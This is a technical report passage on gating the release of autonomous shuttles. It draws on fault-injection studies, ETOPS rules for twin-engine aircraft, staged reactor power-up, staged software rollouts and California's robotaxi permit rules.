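Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, define each fault by its type, the condition that activates it, its duration, its severity and the hazard they expect to follow. A gate also needs the expected response, because that is what the testers check. For the shuttle, one entry might read:

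1. **Fault type:** the mobile data connection fails in both directions.
2. **Trigger:** the shuttle is 30 metres from a junction at 20 mph, and has just asked remote staff for help.
3. **Duration:** 40 seconds.
4. **Severity:** the shuttle loses every message. In a milder version it loses every other message.
5. **Expected response:** the shuttle detects the loss within 2 seconds, stops clear of the junction within 15, and moves off only after the connection has been steady for 10 seconds.

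The testers first run the scenario without the fault. If the shuttle gets into trouble anyway, they can't use the trial to judge how it handles network losses. They then inject the fault and check the modem's log to confirm that the connection really failed. They keep recording until the shuttle is back in normal service, since it may have problems restarting even if it stopped properly. Before the next trial, they restore the original state so that leftover errors don't affect the result.

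The choice of trigger depends on the test's purpose. Tsai and Hariri activate faults at the points where a wrong command is likely to do the most damage, which is an efficient way to find weaknesses. Trials that count toward the pass mark still need triggers drawn from real records.

Lambertenghi and colleagues began with the most severe version of each disturbance and tried milder ones only if the car failed. This saves time on a real vehicle but can miss failures at milder levels. On their recorded data, two of the camera disturbances did the most damage at a middle severity.

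### Lost camera frames and memory errors

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports hardware-in-the-loop tests of a driving system that lost camera frames. One computer simulated the road and traffic, and an embedded Nvidia computer ran the driving software. The table gives the share of runs in which the simulated car completed its task.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
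| Following another vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Turning on a sharp curve | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

Losing a tenth of its frames had little effect on the car when it was following, but made it fail to complete overtaking nearly half the time. A developer who tested only following would miss this. The fault list for a gate should therefore pair each condition with the manoeuvres it affects most. An incomplete task is not always a crash, so these figures are not rates of harmful failure.

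The rig can also flip single bits in the processor's registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation. Bit flips did the least damage in the software that interprets camera images, more in the software that plans the route, and the most in the software that controls the steering and brakes, where a mistake directly affects the wheels.

FaultGene is a language model that writes such tests. An engineer gives it an ordinary driving scenario and a description of a fault, and it writes a scenario program for the simulator. Yuan and Kurdahi trained it on 600 combinations of scenario and fault and tested it on 200 others. For the driving system in the table, 68 percent of an untrained model's programs compiled and 81 percent of those ran to the end, so about 55 percent were usable. Training raised the usable share to about 89 percent.

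The manoeuvres ranked in the same order of difficulty in the generated tests as in the hand-made ones, but their success rates differed. With a tenth of frames lost, overtaking succeeded in 62 percent of the generated tests and 55 percent of the hand-made ones. During development, Yuan and Kurdahi also revised any scenario in which the fault had no visible effect on safety, sometimes by making the fault more severe. This is suitable for finding weaknesses, but it means that a failure rate from these tests can't be compared with a pass mark.

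The paper's efficiency figures are estimates. Yuan and Kurdahi assume an engineer needs 12 hours to prepare the scenarios for each fault type and FaultGene needs 10 minutes, which makes preparation 72 times faster. For 20 fault types and 1,000 runs, they calculate that the total falls from 440 hours to 203. The runs account for 200 hours of both totals. The calculation leaves out the time a person would need to check the generated tests, about one in nine of which would not work.

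### False perceptions

A car can also act on wrong information about its surroundings. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* by altering the list of nearby vehicles that the perception software passes to the control software. The method works for any sensor because it inserts the error directly instead of simulating its cause.

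In their simulation, a car had to cross a junction without signals while five vehicles with right of way approached from the side. The researchers analysed 8,695 baseline runs and 9,661 runs set up for one of six kinds of false perception. They report the change in the odds of a collision, where the odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one.

| False perception | Odds of a collision compared with baseline |
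|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.2 times |
| The car cannot see part of its surroundings | 4.9 times |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.5 times |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| The picture arrives late | 1.8 times |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong distance | 1.5 times (could be chance) |
| All six together | 3.1 times |

Small details of the fault greatly changed its effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, but 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. An error of 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while the same error to the left had no clear effect, probably because of the direction of the traffic. The ranking therefore applies only to this junction and this simplified control software, and could easily be different at another junction.

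The overall figure of 3.1 also understates the danger of a fault that is present. Half the runs set up for a false perception were meant to have a permanent one, but the simulator drew lots at the start of each run to decide whether to inject it. The chances were 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent, which average about 18 percent. In roughly four out of five of these runs, nothing was wrong. About 1 percent of baseline runs ended in a collision, and about 4 percent of the runs in this group. If p is the collision rate with the fault really present, and the other runs were like the baseline, then

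4% = 18% × p + 82% × 1%

which makes p about 18 percent. For a gate, this is the figure that matters, because it is a conditional failure probability. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that later studies report how many times the fault was actually active.

Their results for distance are harder to accept. In the baseline, the car came within 8.62 metres of the nearest vehicle on average, and in the permanent group it came 1.73 metres closer. If the 18 percent of runs with a fault had caused all of that difference, those runs would have needed to average 9.5 metres closer, more than the whole distance. Something besides the fault must have differed between the two groups, perhaps the extra load on the simulator from the injection software. The collision results look sounder, since the odds of a collision stayed near the baseline when the chance of a fault was 1 or 5 percent and rose to 8.5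 times the baseline at 50 percent. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping the injection software on during baseline runs without injecting any faults.

### Faults in high-level commands

A vehicle can also drive well but head for the wrong place. Tsai and Hariri injected faults into a simulated car's navigation commands, so that the car skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted area or used too much fuel to finish. The equivalent for a shuttle would be an instruction to turn into a street that the police have closed.

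Each of the six arrangements went through 108 simulations. Without a monitor, the car completed its mission in 44 percent of runs. With the three monitors that checked only for dangers such as a collision, the completion rate was between 40 and 48 percent, and none of them detected any faulty commands. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised the rate to 73 percent. The runs used only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so they were less varied than one might expect from 108 runs, but the improvement is large.

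In all 30 remaining failures, the monitor had triggered the fallback, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane. Even so, 24 of them included a failure of basic driving safety. A gate that counted triggering the fallback as a pass would have passed all 30.

### Defining success before the test

Popular measures of driving can reward the wrong behaviour. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested seven driving programs in a simulated street where two parked cars left a gap of varying width. When the gap was too narrow to pass through, the right decision was to stop. But the usual score multiplies progress along the route by a penalty for collisions and other violations, so a program can score higher by colliding if that gets it further along the route. One program hit the parked cars in all 12 of its runs at gaps that were too narrow and averaged 52 points.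 Four others stopped in all or nearly all of their runs at such gaps and averaged between 38 and 41.

Bulat and colleagues propose a measure that they call decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable gaps passed cleanly + share of blocked gaps where it stopped)

A program that always stops scores only 50 percent. This is useful for a gate because a shuttle that never moves could pass a test that counted only collisions. Across the driving tests that included a reason to stop, the best program scored 74 percent. Testers determined the right answer by measuring the gap. In another test, an expert program hit an obstacle in every run even though there was always room to pass. Testers who had used that program as their standard would have wrongly concluded that the street was blocked.

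For a shuttle in a degraded condition, the gate should set limits on four things before the first trial.

- **Time to detect the fault**, counted from when the fault begins. At 20 mph a shuttle travels about nine metres for every second it fails to notice.
- **Time to reach the safe state.** This also starts when the fault begins, or a slow detector would make the stop look quick.
- **Effect on others.** The testers record whether the stopped shuttle endangers anyone or blocks their way.
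- **Recovery**, which covers how long the shuttle takes to return to service, whether somebody has to go to it, and whether it restarts too soon.

Some systems can detect trouble before they fail. Hobbs and colleagues fitted the satellite's controller with a monitor that predicts how well it will perform. In a flight test, the predicted performance began to fall after about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. An alarm based on the prediction could have given nearly six minutes' warning. A gate that counts such warnings in a system's favor should also limit false alarms. When no fault was present, Tsai and Hariri's monitor rejected between 1 and 11 percent of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted.

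### When "it stopped safely" is a failure

Suppose the shuttle loses its network on a narrow street beside a hospital. It detects the loss after one second, slows down, switches on its hazard lights and stops after nine seconds. Nobody is hurt, but the shuttle has stopped on the tram track, and remote staff cannot move it without the network. A recovery crew arrives 26 minutes later and finds two trams and an ambulance waiting behind the shuttle.

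| Measure | Result | Judged as a vehicle | Judged as part of the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 second | Pass (limit 2 seconds) | Pass |
| Stop | 9 seconds, no contact | Pass (limit 15 seconds) | Pass |
| Position | On the tram track, blocking an ambulance | Not measured | Failure |
| Recovery | 26 minutes | Not measured | Failure (limit 5 minutes) |

If one network loss in ten ends like this, a test of 2,995 trials could record no failures when judged by the vehicle's performance, but about 300 when judged by the effect on the street. The developer could honestly report the first result. The robotaxis that stopped during San Francisco's blackout raised the same question, on a larger scale, of which standard to use.

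Nascimento and colleagues' experiment had a similar gap. Neither of their two measures counted a run as a failure if it ended with the car waiting indefinitely at the junction, and they suggest that future studies also record unsuccessful crossings.

The gate should therefore list the places where a stop counts as a failure, such as junctions, tram tracks and the exits of fire stations. The fire service and the tram operator should help write the list, since a stopped shuttle could block their vehicles. The test site needs to include these places, even if they are only painted on the tarmac, or no trial can fail for this reason. Stopping on a tram track may still be the best choice for a shuttle that has lost all its cameras. The testers can count such cases separately and give them their own pass mark.

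### How tests mislead

A developer that knows the test scenarios can tune the system to them, even without meaning to cheat. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), which tests a way of combining camera and lidar data, kept its test routes out of training and used new random seeds. Those running a gate can do the same by publishing the kinds of condition it covers but not the exact trials, and by writing new trials for each attempt. They should also check whether the system has got worse at other tasks. When Bulat and colleagues retrained a warehouse robot in two ways, both new versions passed through more gaps cleanly, but neither stopped at blocked ones any more.

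A car with a bad camera can rely on its lidar, and vice versa, so it may pass separate tests of the two sensors yet fail when both are degraded. The study of camera and lidar data replayed each route with the camera corrupted, with the lidar corrupted, and with both corrupted. Nascimento and colleagues injected only one kind of false perception in each run, so their results cannot show whether two together would be worse than the sum of their separate effects.

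On the day of an important test, the people on duty are often the ones who built the system. If the engineer who wrote the software can restart a shuttle in 40 seconds but the night shift needs 12 minutes, the test should use the night shift. Staff should know the month of a drill but not the day. A trial counts as a failure if anyone helps who would not be there in normal service.

Nascimento and colleagues discarded and repeated runs in which the simulator crashed. This was probably harmless, because the final numbers fell about 3 percent short of the approximate plan in both groups, with and without false perceptions. Discarding runs can be a serious problem in a deployment gate. If a developer reports 2,995 clean trials and discards ten others as equipment errors, but the shuttle's own overloaded computer caused all ten, the true failure rate is about one in 300, more than three times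 a limit of one in 1,000. A discarded run should count as a failure unless an independent reviewer agrees that the test equipment caused the error.

Testers can also leave out difficult trials before testing begins. Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded disturbances that their computers could not apply fast enough on a moving car. These included two detailed models of snow, which had been among the three most damaging lidar disturbances in tests on recorded data. One took about 35 seconds to process a single scan, when the limit was a fifth of a second. For the street tests, the researchers used a simpler imitation of snow, which was a sensible substitute but did not test the same conditions.

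**Some simulators are never checked against reality.** Hobbs and colleagues checked theirs after the satellite's flight by rerunning the test on the ground from the same starting position and comparing the results. The simulated and real orientation mostly differed by less than five degrees, with the largest differences just after big turns. This is good evidence that the simulator is accurate in normal operation, but they had not yet injected faults into the sensors or actuators, so the comparison cannot show that it is accurate when something is broken. The shuttle's developer could cut the network 30 times on a track, repeat each case in simulation from the same position and speed, and compare the stopping distances. If the simulated shuttle usually stops three metres shorter, its clean trials near a junction should not count.

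### What independent witnesses add

Most of these problems come from choices the developer makes out of sight, such as which runs to discard or who is on duty. A witness from outside the company can check those choices without repeating the whole test.

Before the first trial, the witness should receive the test plan, the definition of success and a digital fingerprint of the software, so that any later change to them would be noticed. During the test, the witness draws each fault at random from the agreed list and confirms that it took effect. Afterwards, the witness accounts for every run that started, including abandoned ones, and compares the total with the number in the developer's report.

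A witness cannot watch thousands of simulated runs, but checking a random sample is enough to expose widespread misreporting. If the developer has misreported 5 percent of its runs, a witness who checks 59 chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The witness should check the original recordings rather than repeat the runs, because a repeat may turn out differently even if the developer reported the original correctly. Bulat and colleagues found that their driving simulator did not reproduce a run exactly even with the same random seed. Such a sample could easily miss a single misreported failure, so the witness should also read the records of all discarded runs and attend the live drills in person.

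A witness can't tell from the recordings whether the list of conditions is complete or whether the simulator is accurate. A specialist with time to examine the design has to judge that. The witness also has little reason to be strict if the developer chose the witness's firm, pays its fees and can hire another one next time. The body that decides whether the shuttle may enter service should choose the firm, even if the developer pays.

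## Linking test results to each stage of release

After a shuttle has passed its network-loss trials in front of an independent witness, someone still has to decide how many shuttles may run, on which streets and for how long. Aviation and nuclear regulators have made similar decisions for decades. Both require evidence from degraded conditions, such as an aircraft with one engine stopped or a reactor cut off from the grid.

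### Twin-engine aircraft far from an airport

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if one fails it has to divert to the nearest suitable airport. The further away that airport is, the longer the aircraft depends on the remaining engine. Regulators therefore limit the distance, which they measure in minutes of flight on one engine in still air. The rules for twin-engine flights beyond the basic limit of 60 minutes are called ETOPS (originally "extended twin-engine operations", now "extended operations").

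According to *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), a guide for airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the first limit dates from 1936, when operators of aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were landing fields every 100 miles along the route. The 60-minute limit followed in 1953. As jet engines became more reliable, the FAA allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, and in 2000 it added 207 minutes for the North Pacific. *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), a rule published in the Federal Register, turned this guidance into regulation, which now also covers flights beyond 180 minutes.

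The current limits for aircraft with two engines are in Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix P to Part 121*.

| Longest diversion | Where it applies | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | Caribbean and western Atlantic, and other areas under stricter maintenance and equipment rules | Enough good experience with this aircraft and engine, but no ETOPS approval of the type |
| 90 minutes | Micronesia | Type approved for at least 120 minutes |
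| 120 minutes | Any area | Type approved for at least 120 minutes |
| 138 minutes | Any area | For airlines with 120-minute approval, only on specific flights that need it |
| 180 minutes | Any area | Type approved for at least 180 minutes |
| 207 minutes | North Pacific | 180-minute approval, and only on flights with no available airport within 180 minutes |
| 240 minutes | North polar area and the Pacific north of the equator | The same, with a type approved for more than 180 minutes |
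| 240 minutes | Listed ocean areas south of the equator | 180-minute approval and a type approved for more than 180 minutes |
| Over 240 minutes | Named city pairs on listed southern routes | Two years at 180 minutes or more, including one year at 240 |

An airline needs approval for both the aircraft type and its own operation. For the type, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets a maximum rate of in-flight engine shutdowns across the world fleet, with a stricter limit for longer diversions. Once the airline is flying, it must also monitor its own shutdown rate against the thresholds in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*.

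| Longest diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, type approval | Rate above which the airline must investigate | Chance that the second engine stops during the diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 in 25,000 |

The last column is the type-approval rate multiplied by the length of the diversion in hours. It gives the probability of losing the second engine during the diversion, given that the first has already stopped. Although the diversion doubles from 120 to 240 minutes, this probability falls by more than half.

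That calculation treats the two engines as independent. Defense Daily, a trade publication, calculated that at the 0.01 rate an aircraft on eight-hour flights would have one shutdown in about 6,200 flights. Combined with the 1 in 25,000 in the table, that implies a double failure about once in 155 million flights. When independent double failures are this rare, a shared cause such as contaminated fuel or a mechanic's mistake is probably the greater danger. The regulations therefore restrict maintenance on both engines during the same visit. If an airline can't avoid it, either different technicians must work on the two engines or a second qualified person must supervise. The result must then be tested.

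### Evidence from an aircraft with one engine stopped

A low shutdown rate makes a diversion unlikely but does not show that the aircraft would survive one. The FAA therefore requires a flight test in which the crew diverts with one engine off and the worst failures of other important systems that could occur in service. The aircraft must also have at least three independent sources of electrical power.

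Some equipment works for only a limited time, such as the system that suppresses a fire in the cargo hold. For a 207-minute diversion, the Code of Federal Regulations requires this system, and the most time-limited of the other important systems, to last at least 222 minutes. A system proven for 180 minutes would not qualify, however reliable it was during that time.

The FAA also recommends that airlines test a backup system in service. Many twin-engine aircraft carry an auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that can supply electricity if an engine stops. The unit may sit unused for hours in very cold air, which a test on the ground would not reproduce, so the test is to start it after at least two hours at altitude. If fewer than 95 percent of these starts succeed over twelve months, the airline should look for a common cause.

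The original path to 180 minutes required the world fleet to have 250,000 engine-hours of experience with the same combination of aircraft and engine. The airline also needed a year with that combination before it could fly at 120 minutes, and another year at 120 before it could fly at 180. That much fleet experience gives only a rough estimate of the shutdown rate. A fleet that flew 250,000 engine-hours in a year and had five shutdowns would meet the 180-minute rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, but with so few events, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate is about 0.042, roughly twice the required rate.

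Regulators now accept other evidence as well. A manufacturer can replace the 250,000 hours with an extensive test programme that includes maximum-length diversions on one engine. An airline can skip the years of experience by showing that its maintenance and flight procedures work. According to the FAA, most approvals after the late 1980s used this faster method. The airline and the FAA agree on a series of "review gates", each covering procedures that the airline has to prove. The reviews normally start six months before the first ETOPS flight and continue for at least six months after it.

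Regulators can reasonably disagree about how much tests can replace service experience. When the Boeing 777 entered service in the 1990s, the FAA immediately allowed it to fly routes up to 180 minutes' single-engine flying time from a diversion airport, while European regulators limited it to 120 minutes for the first year. The tests produced the engine failures of most concern, which might never have happened in a year of normal flying, but a year of service can reveal maintenance errors that nobody thought to test for.

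*CAAP 21* (2005), from the United Arab Emirates' aviation regulator, the GCAA, allows a continuous curve of diversion time against engine reliability instead of fixed steps. A curve rewards small improvements, but it also gives an airline a reason to argue over every engine shutdown. Steps are easier to check and are probably the better choice for a new kind of system whose reliability nobody can estimate precisely.

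### When an airline's record gets worse

An airline must report every unplanned engine shutdown to the FAA within 96 hours, along with events such as a sudden loss of thrust. Reporting losses of thrust matters because the shutdown rate doesn't count engines that keep running but produce too little power. If an airline's shutdown rate over the past twelve months exceeds the threshold, the airline must review its whole operation and send the FAA a report within 30 days.

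The manufacturers that hold the approvals for the aircraft and engine must also issue service information to keep the world fleet's shutdown rate within set levels, under a regulation quoted in a training document from the Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA, 2024).

The FAA states that it will not revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high engine shutdown rate, since the cause may be a design fault for which the airline is not responsible. If the airline's own maintenance or procedures are the cause, the FAA may shorten its diversion limit. The FAA also points out that one shutdown can push a small fleet far over the threshold. Two twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 16,000 engine-hours, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.0625 per 1,000 engine-hours, more than twice the 0.03 threshold for 180 minutes.

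This allowance is fair to airlines, but a shuttle developer that operates its own fleet should not get it, because the developer is responsible for both design and maintenance. Passengers also face the same risk whoever is at fault.

For 180 minutes, the type needs a rate of 0.02 or lower to qualify, but an airline has to investigate only when its rate exceeds 0.03. If the two thresholds were the same, a fleet close to the limit could move in and out of compliance by chance. A gate for shuttles could likewise require better results to enter a stage than to stay in it.

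### Raising a reactor's power in steps

Nuclear engineers bring a single reactor to full power in stages, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes in Regulatory Guide 1.68, *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants*. The operator first tests the plant's systems without a chain reaction, then loads the fuel, starts the reactor and runs tests at very low power. After that, the operator raises power in steps, to about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. At each step, engineers run the tests assigned to that level and review the results before going higher.

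Some of these tests deliberately disturb the plant. In a turbine trip test, the operator suddenly stops the turbine, which normally uses the reactor's steam, and checks that the plant settles down as its designers calculated. The operator does this at full power, where the disturbance is greatest. In another test, done at low power (typically 10 to 20 percent), the operator cuts off the outside electricity that normally runs the plant's pumps to check that the emergency generators start and keep the reactor cool.

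The test is safer at low power because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Immediately after a long run at full power, this heat is about 6 percent of the earlier output. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power would still produce about 180 megawatts, compared with 36 after a similar run at 20 percent power. If the emergency generators failed during the low-power test, the operator would have much more time to respond.

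The same low level also limits what the test can prove. The test is good evidence that the generators start and the right pumps come on, which should work the same way at any power. It is much weaker evidence that the pumps can remove five times as much heat, so the operator needs calculations and separate tests of the pumps' capacity. Any test in a small stage can show that a backup works, but not that it has enough capacity for a larger stage.

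### Rules for each stage

Both examples suggest the same rules for a staged release:

- Each stage has a limit that an inspector can check. FAA's *N 8900.543* concerns the document in which an airline's maximum diversion times are written down. A limit for shuttles could be a number of vehicles, a list of streets and a set of hours.
- The evidence matches the limit. An aircraft that may be 207 minutes from an airport needs fire suppression that lasts longer than 207 minutes, and a fleet of 800 shuttles needs remote staff who can cope with 800.
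- A named official decides. In the faster ETOPS process, a local FAA office oversees the airline's tests, but FAA headquarters has to agree before the airline gets its approval.
- The response to a failure is in writing before the stage begins. It says who investigates, how soon they report and what the fleet may do in the meantime.
- A trigger moves the fleet back a stage. California can also restrict a robotaxi fleet after trouble, but a trigger set in advance saves an argument about whether the trouble was serious enough.

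For the shuttles, the stages might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Stage | Limit | Evidence needed first | Trigger for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 shuttles with attendants, one district | Track tests of network loss, and a drill in which attendants move every shuttle | Any harmful failure |
| 2 | 50 shuttles without attendants, one district | The full pass mark for network loss, and a remote-assistance drill with 50 shuttles | One harmful failure in a network loss |
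| 3 | 800 shuttles, whole city | A remote-assistance drill with 800 shuttles, and network-loss trials on the new streets | Two harmful failures in network losses within a year |

The third trigger looks more lenient than the second because the fleet is larger. Suppose each shuttle runs 4,000 hours a year and loses its network once in 10,000 hours, and the pass mark allows one harmful failure in 1,000 losses. Fifty shuttles would have 20 losses a year, and a fleet at the limit would average one harmful failure in 50 years. If one happens in the first year, the shuttles are probably worse than their test results. But 800 shuttles would have 320 losses a year, so a fleet at the limit would have a 27 percent chance of at least one harmful failure in a year and only a 4 percent chance of two or more. The operator should still investigate the first failure immediately.

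An operator can return from stage 2 to stage 1 only if it still has attendants. If it has dismissed them all, it would have to stop the service, which it will be reluctant to do. The gate should therefore either require the operator to keep enough trained attendants for 20 shuttles or specify that the trigger suspends the service.

### Why a small stage may not vouch for a large one

Suppose a city-wide disruption makes each vehicle ask for remote assistance six times an hour, and each request takes one minute. The average number of busy assistants is

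vehicles × 6 requests an hour × 1/60 of an hour

A fleet of 50 vehicles would need 5 assistants. A team of 20 could easily handle that, and the operator could truthfully report that every vehicle got help immediately. With 800 vehicles, the fleet would need 80 assistants, and the same team would be overwhelmed.

The queue for help eventually stops growing because a vehicle already waiting for help does not request it again. With enough assistants, each vehicle in the disruption would drive for nine minutes and then spend one minute getting help. If there were only 20 assistants, each vehicle would stand still for about 31 minutes after every nine minutes of driving, so about 620 of the 800 vehicles would be stationary at any moment.

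The next table shows why it is risky for an operator to rely on noticing the problem early as the fleet grows. It assumes that requests arrive at random and that the time each one takes varies around an average of one minute.

| Vehicles | Assistants needed on average | Average wait with a team of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | Almost none |
| 160 | 16 | 4 seconds |
| 190 | 19 | 45 seconds |
| 800 | 80 | About 30 minutes |

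As the fleet grows from 50 to 160 vehicles, the wait remains too short for anyone to notice. At 190 vehicles, the wait is eleven times as long as at 160. A trend drawn from the first two rows would not usefully predict the waits in the last two.

The operator must therefore run load tests at the size of the next stage. It can connect its 50 real vehicles and 750 simulated ones to the assistants' screens, and have all 800 ask for help at the disrupted rate. The simulated vehicles should stop and wait as real ones would, and the assistants should not be able to tell which are which. The drill should last several hours, since a tired team may take longer over each request. If requests took 90 seconds on average, 800 vehicles would need 120 assistants.

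Hiring 80 assistants would not be enough either, because they would be busy all the time and a queue would still build up whenever requests bunched together. The operator could hire more, or change the vehicles to request help less often. If each vehicle requested help once an hour instead of six times, 800 vehicles would need about 13 assistants on average, and the team of 20 would probably cope. But the vehicles would then make more decisions alone, and the developer would have to test those decisions.

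Other shared resources need the same treatment. If five vehicles in a fleet of 50 stop, two recovery crews that each take 30 minutes per vehicle can clear them in 90 minutes. If the same share of a fleet of 800 stops, the same crews need 20 hours to clear all 80 vehicles.

If the operator can show that its staff cope with 300 vehicles but not with 800, the stage should be limited to 300. ETOPS works the same way, in that an aircraft whose fire suppression lasts 195 minutes does not get approval for 207-minute diversions.

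### Which changes reopen the gate

Permission to release applies to the version of the system that passed the tests, and the operator will soon want to change the system. Before deciding which tests to repeat, the operator should ask whether the change could affect how the system detects a degraded condition, how it responds, or who assists it.

Many such changes are to procedures or staffing rather than software. A shuttle operator that halves its night shift changes the system at least as much as one that installs new software. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an airline must submit any substantial change to the maintenance or training procedures on which its ETOPS approval was based, and it cannot make the change until its FAA office has finished the review.

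| Change to the shuttles | What has to be repeated |
|---|---|
| New layout for the passenger display, on its own computer | A short check on a few vehicles |
| New software for braking or for handling faults | The full set of trials for every condition it could affect |
| A different mobile network supplier | Records of how often and how long the network fails, then trials that match them |
| Fewer remote assistants, or a longer script for each request | The load drill at the current fleet size |
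| A new district with tram tracks | Trials of where the shuttles stop |

The team that wrote the update should not decide which tests to repeat. Sanghi (2026), an engineer who works on autonomous industrial vehicles, similarly argues in *Staged rollouts become safety evidence* that a company that does not decide in advance who can pause an update will end up deciding during an incident. He would reserve the strictest checks for changes that affect safety, such as those to fault handling and software timing, and give other updates a shorter trial.

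### Staged updates and rollback

*Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and CISA's Australian counterpart, recommends that software companies release updates in stages. A company should first use an update itself, then send it to a small group of customers (a canary release), and then expand gradually. It should write down acceptable error rates beforehand, and have a way to stop the rollout in an emergency and return customers to the last version that worked (a rollback).

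Sanghi describes the same process for vehicles. Before an update goes to the next group, measurements have to stay within agreed limits for an agreed period. One of his examples is how long the software takes to complete each cycle of work. An update may give the right answers but run slightly slower, so that on some vehicles the computer falls behind and features start to drop out. Releasing to a small group first reveals this problem while it's still easy to stop.

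This works well for faults that appear quickly. Suppose 20 of the 800 shuttles receive an update and drive a total of about 3,000 hours over two weeks. As before, each shuttle loses its network once in 10,000 hours.

| When the new fault shows | Chance of seeing it in two weeks |
|---|---|
| Once in 500 hours of ordinary driving | 99.8% |
| In every network loss | 26% |
| In one of every five network losses | 6% |
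| Only in a city-wide blackout, once in three years | 1% |

In the second row, the operator typically sees no problem and sends the update to the whole fleet. A network loss happens about once in 45 days among 20 shuttles but nearly every day among 800, so the fault appears almost immediately, when every shuttle is already running the new version. In the last row, the fault may stay hidden for years and then affect all 800 shuttles at the same time.

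Deliberately cutting the network on a track is much more likely to reveal the fault than running a longer trial on 20 shuttles, which would help only slightly. If the fault shows in one of every five network losses, 14 deliberate losses have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. At ten minutes each, they take under two and a half hours. An operator should therefore run short degraded-condition tests on every update that touches the driving or communication software, in addition to the canary release. For a change to safety software, these tests are a quick way to reject a bad version, but passing them does not replace the full trials.

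Aviation sometimes combines testing with normal service. After some repairs, the FAA lets an airline check the work during an ordinary passenger flight, provided the check is complete before the aircraft is more than 60 minutes from an airport. If the repair has failed, the crew finds out while an airport is still close. A shuttle could similarly test its backup link each morning on a quiet street near the depot, before it enters the city centre.

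Rollback can also fail in rare conditions. It usually needs a working connection to the vehicles, which a network loss or blackout may have cut. The old version may also be unable to read data saved by the new one. CISA warns companies to plan with extra care for cases where automatic rollback is impossible. For the shuttles, this could mean storing the previous version on each vehicle so that an attendant or recovery crew can restore it without a network once the vehicle has stopped. The operator should rehearse this with the network switched off. Even then, rollback only prevents later failures, so it would not help an ambulance already stuck behind a shuttle.

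Urgent fixes are the hardest case, because the version on the road may be more dangerous than an update that nobody has fully tested. CISA accepts that a company may want to release security fixes faster than routine updates. The operator can reduce the risk by moving the fleet back a stage while it tests the fix. For example, an operator with 800 shuttles could run 50 with the new version and keep the other 750 in the depot. The public would get the benefit of the fix while depending on only 50 vehicles whose response to a network loss is unknown.

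## Robotaxi permits in California, 2025 to 2026

California approves driverless cars in stages, so its permits are a real case to compare with these rules. Waymo had reached the last stage, deployment, by 2025. Over the following year, its cars had trouble in a city-wide blackout, on a night of fireworks and in closed freeway lanes.

Fredly (2026) reported in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the current regulations on 28 April 2026, four months after the blackout, the first of these episodes. The blackout is therefore not evidence that the new rules failed, but it can be used to check whether they require a test that would have revealed the problem.

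The DMV shares responsibility for robotaxi permits with the California Public Utilities Commission, which reviews plans for passenger safety. In a letter dated 14 August 2026, commission manager Huneycutt (2026) discusses Waymo's request for approval of an updated plan that covers a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai.

### What an applicant has to produce

Fredly reports that companies testing ordinary light vehicles must complete at least 50,000 test miles at each phase. Under the California DMV's deployment rules, low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles. Heavy trucks need 500,000 at each phase, though the company can drive up to 400,000 of those miles in other states.

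These distances are too short to include many instances of a rare condition. If a camera fails once in 10,000 miles, a light vehicle will have about five such failures in 50,000 miles. Even if it copes with all five, it could still mishandle up to 45 percent of camera failures, at 95 percent confidence.

The rest of the application is mostly descriptions and certificates. The table lists the duties that matter most for degraded conditions. Its last row comes from the California DMV's testing rules.

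| Subject | What the company supplies | Limit it has to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Test miles | A certificate of the distance, with a year of records on collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles | A minimum distance, but no maximum number of failures |
| Safety case | A description of the argument and its evidence | None in numbers |
| Conditions in which the cars cannot operate reliably | A list, and a description of how the cars react | None |
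| Lost or degraded communication link | A certificate that a backup network exists, and a description of what the car does | None |
| Delays on the link to remote assistants | Average and longest delays, and a description of the tests | None |
| Calls from emergency services | A certificate that staff answer promptly | 30 seconds |
| Emergency messages to keep out of an area | A certificate that the company passes them to its fleet | Two minutes |
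| Tests in controlled conditions before any on public roads | The company's own finding that the cars are safe | What the company "reasonably" decides |

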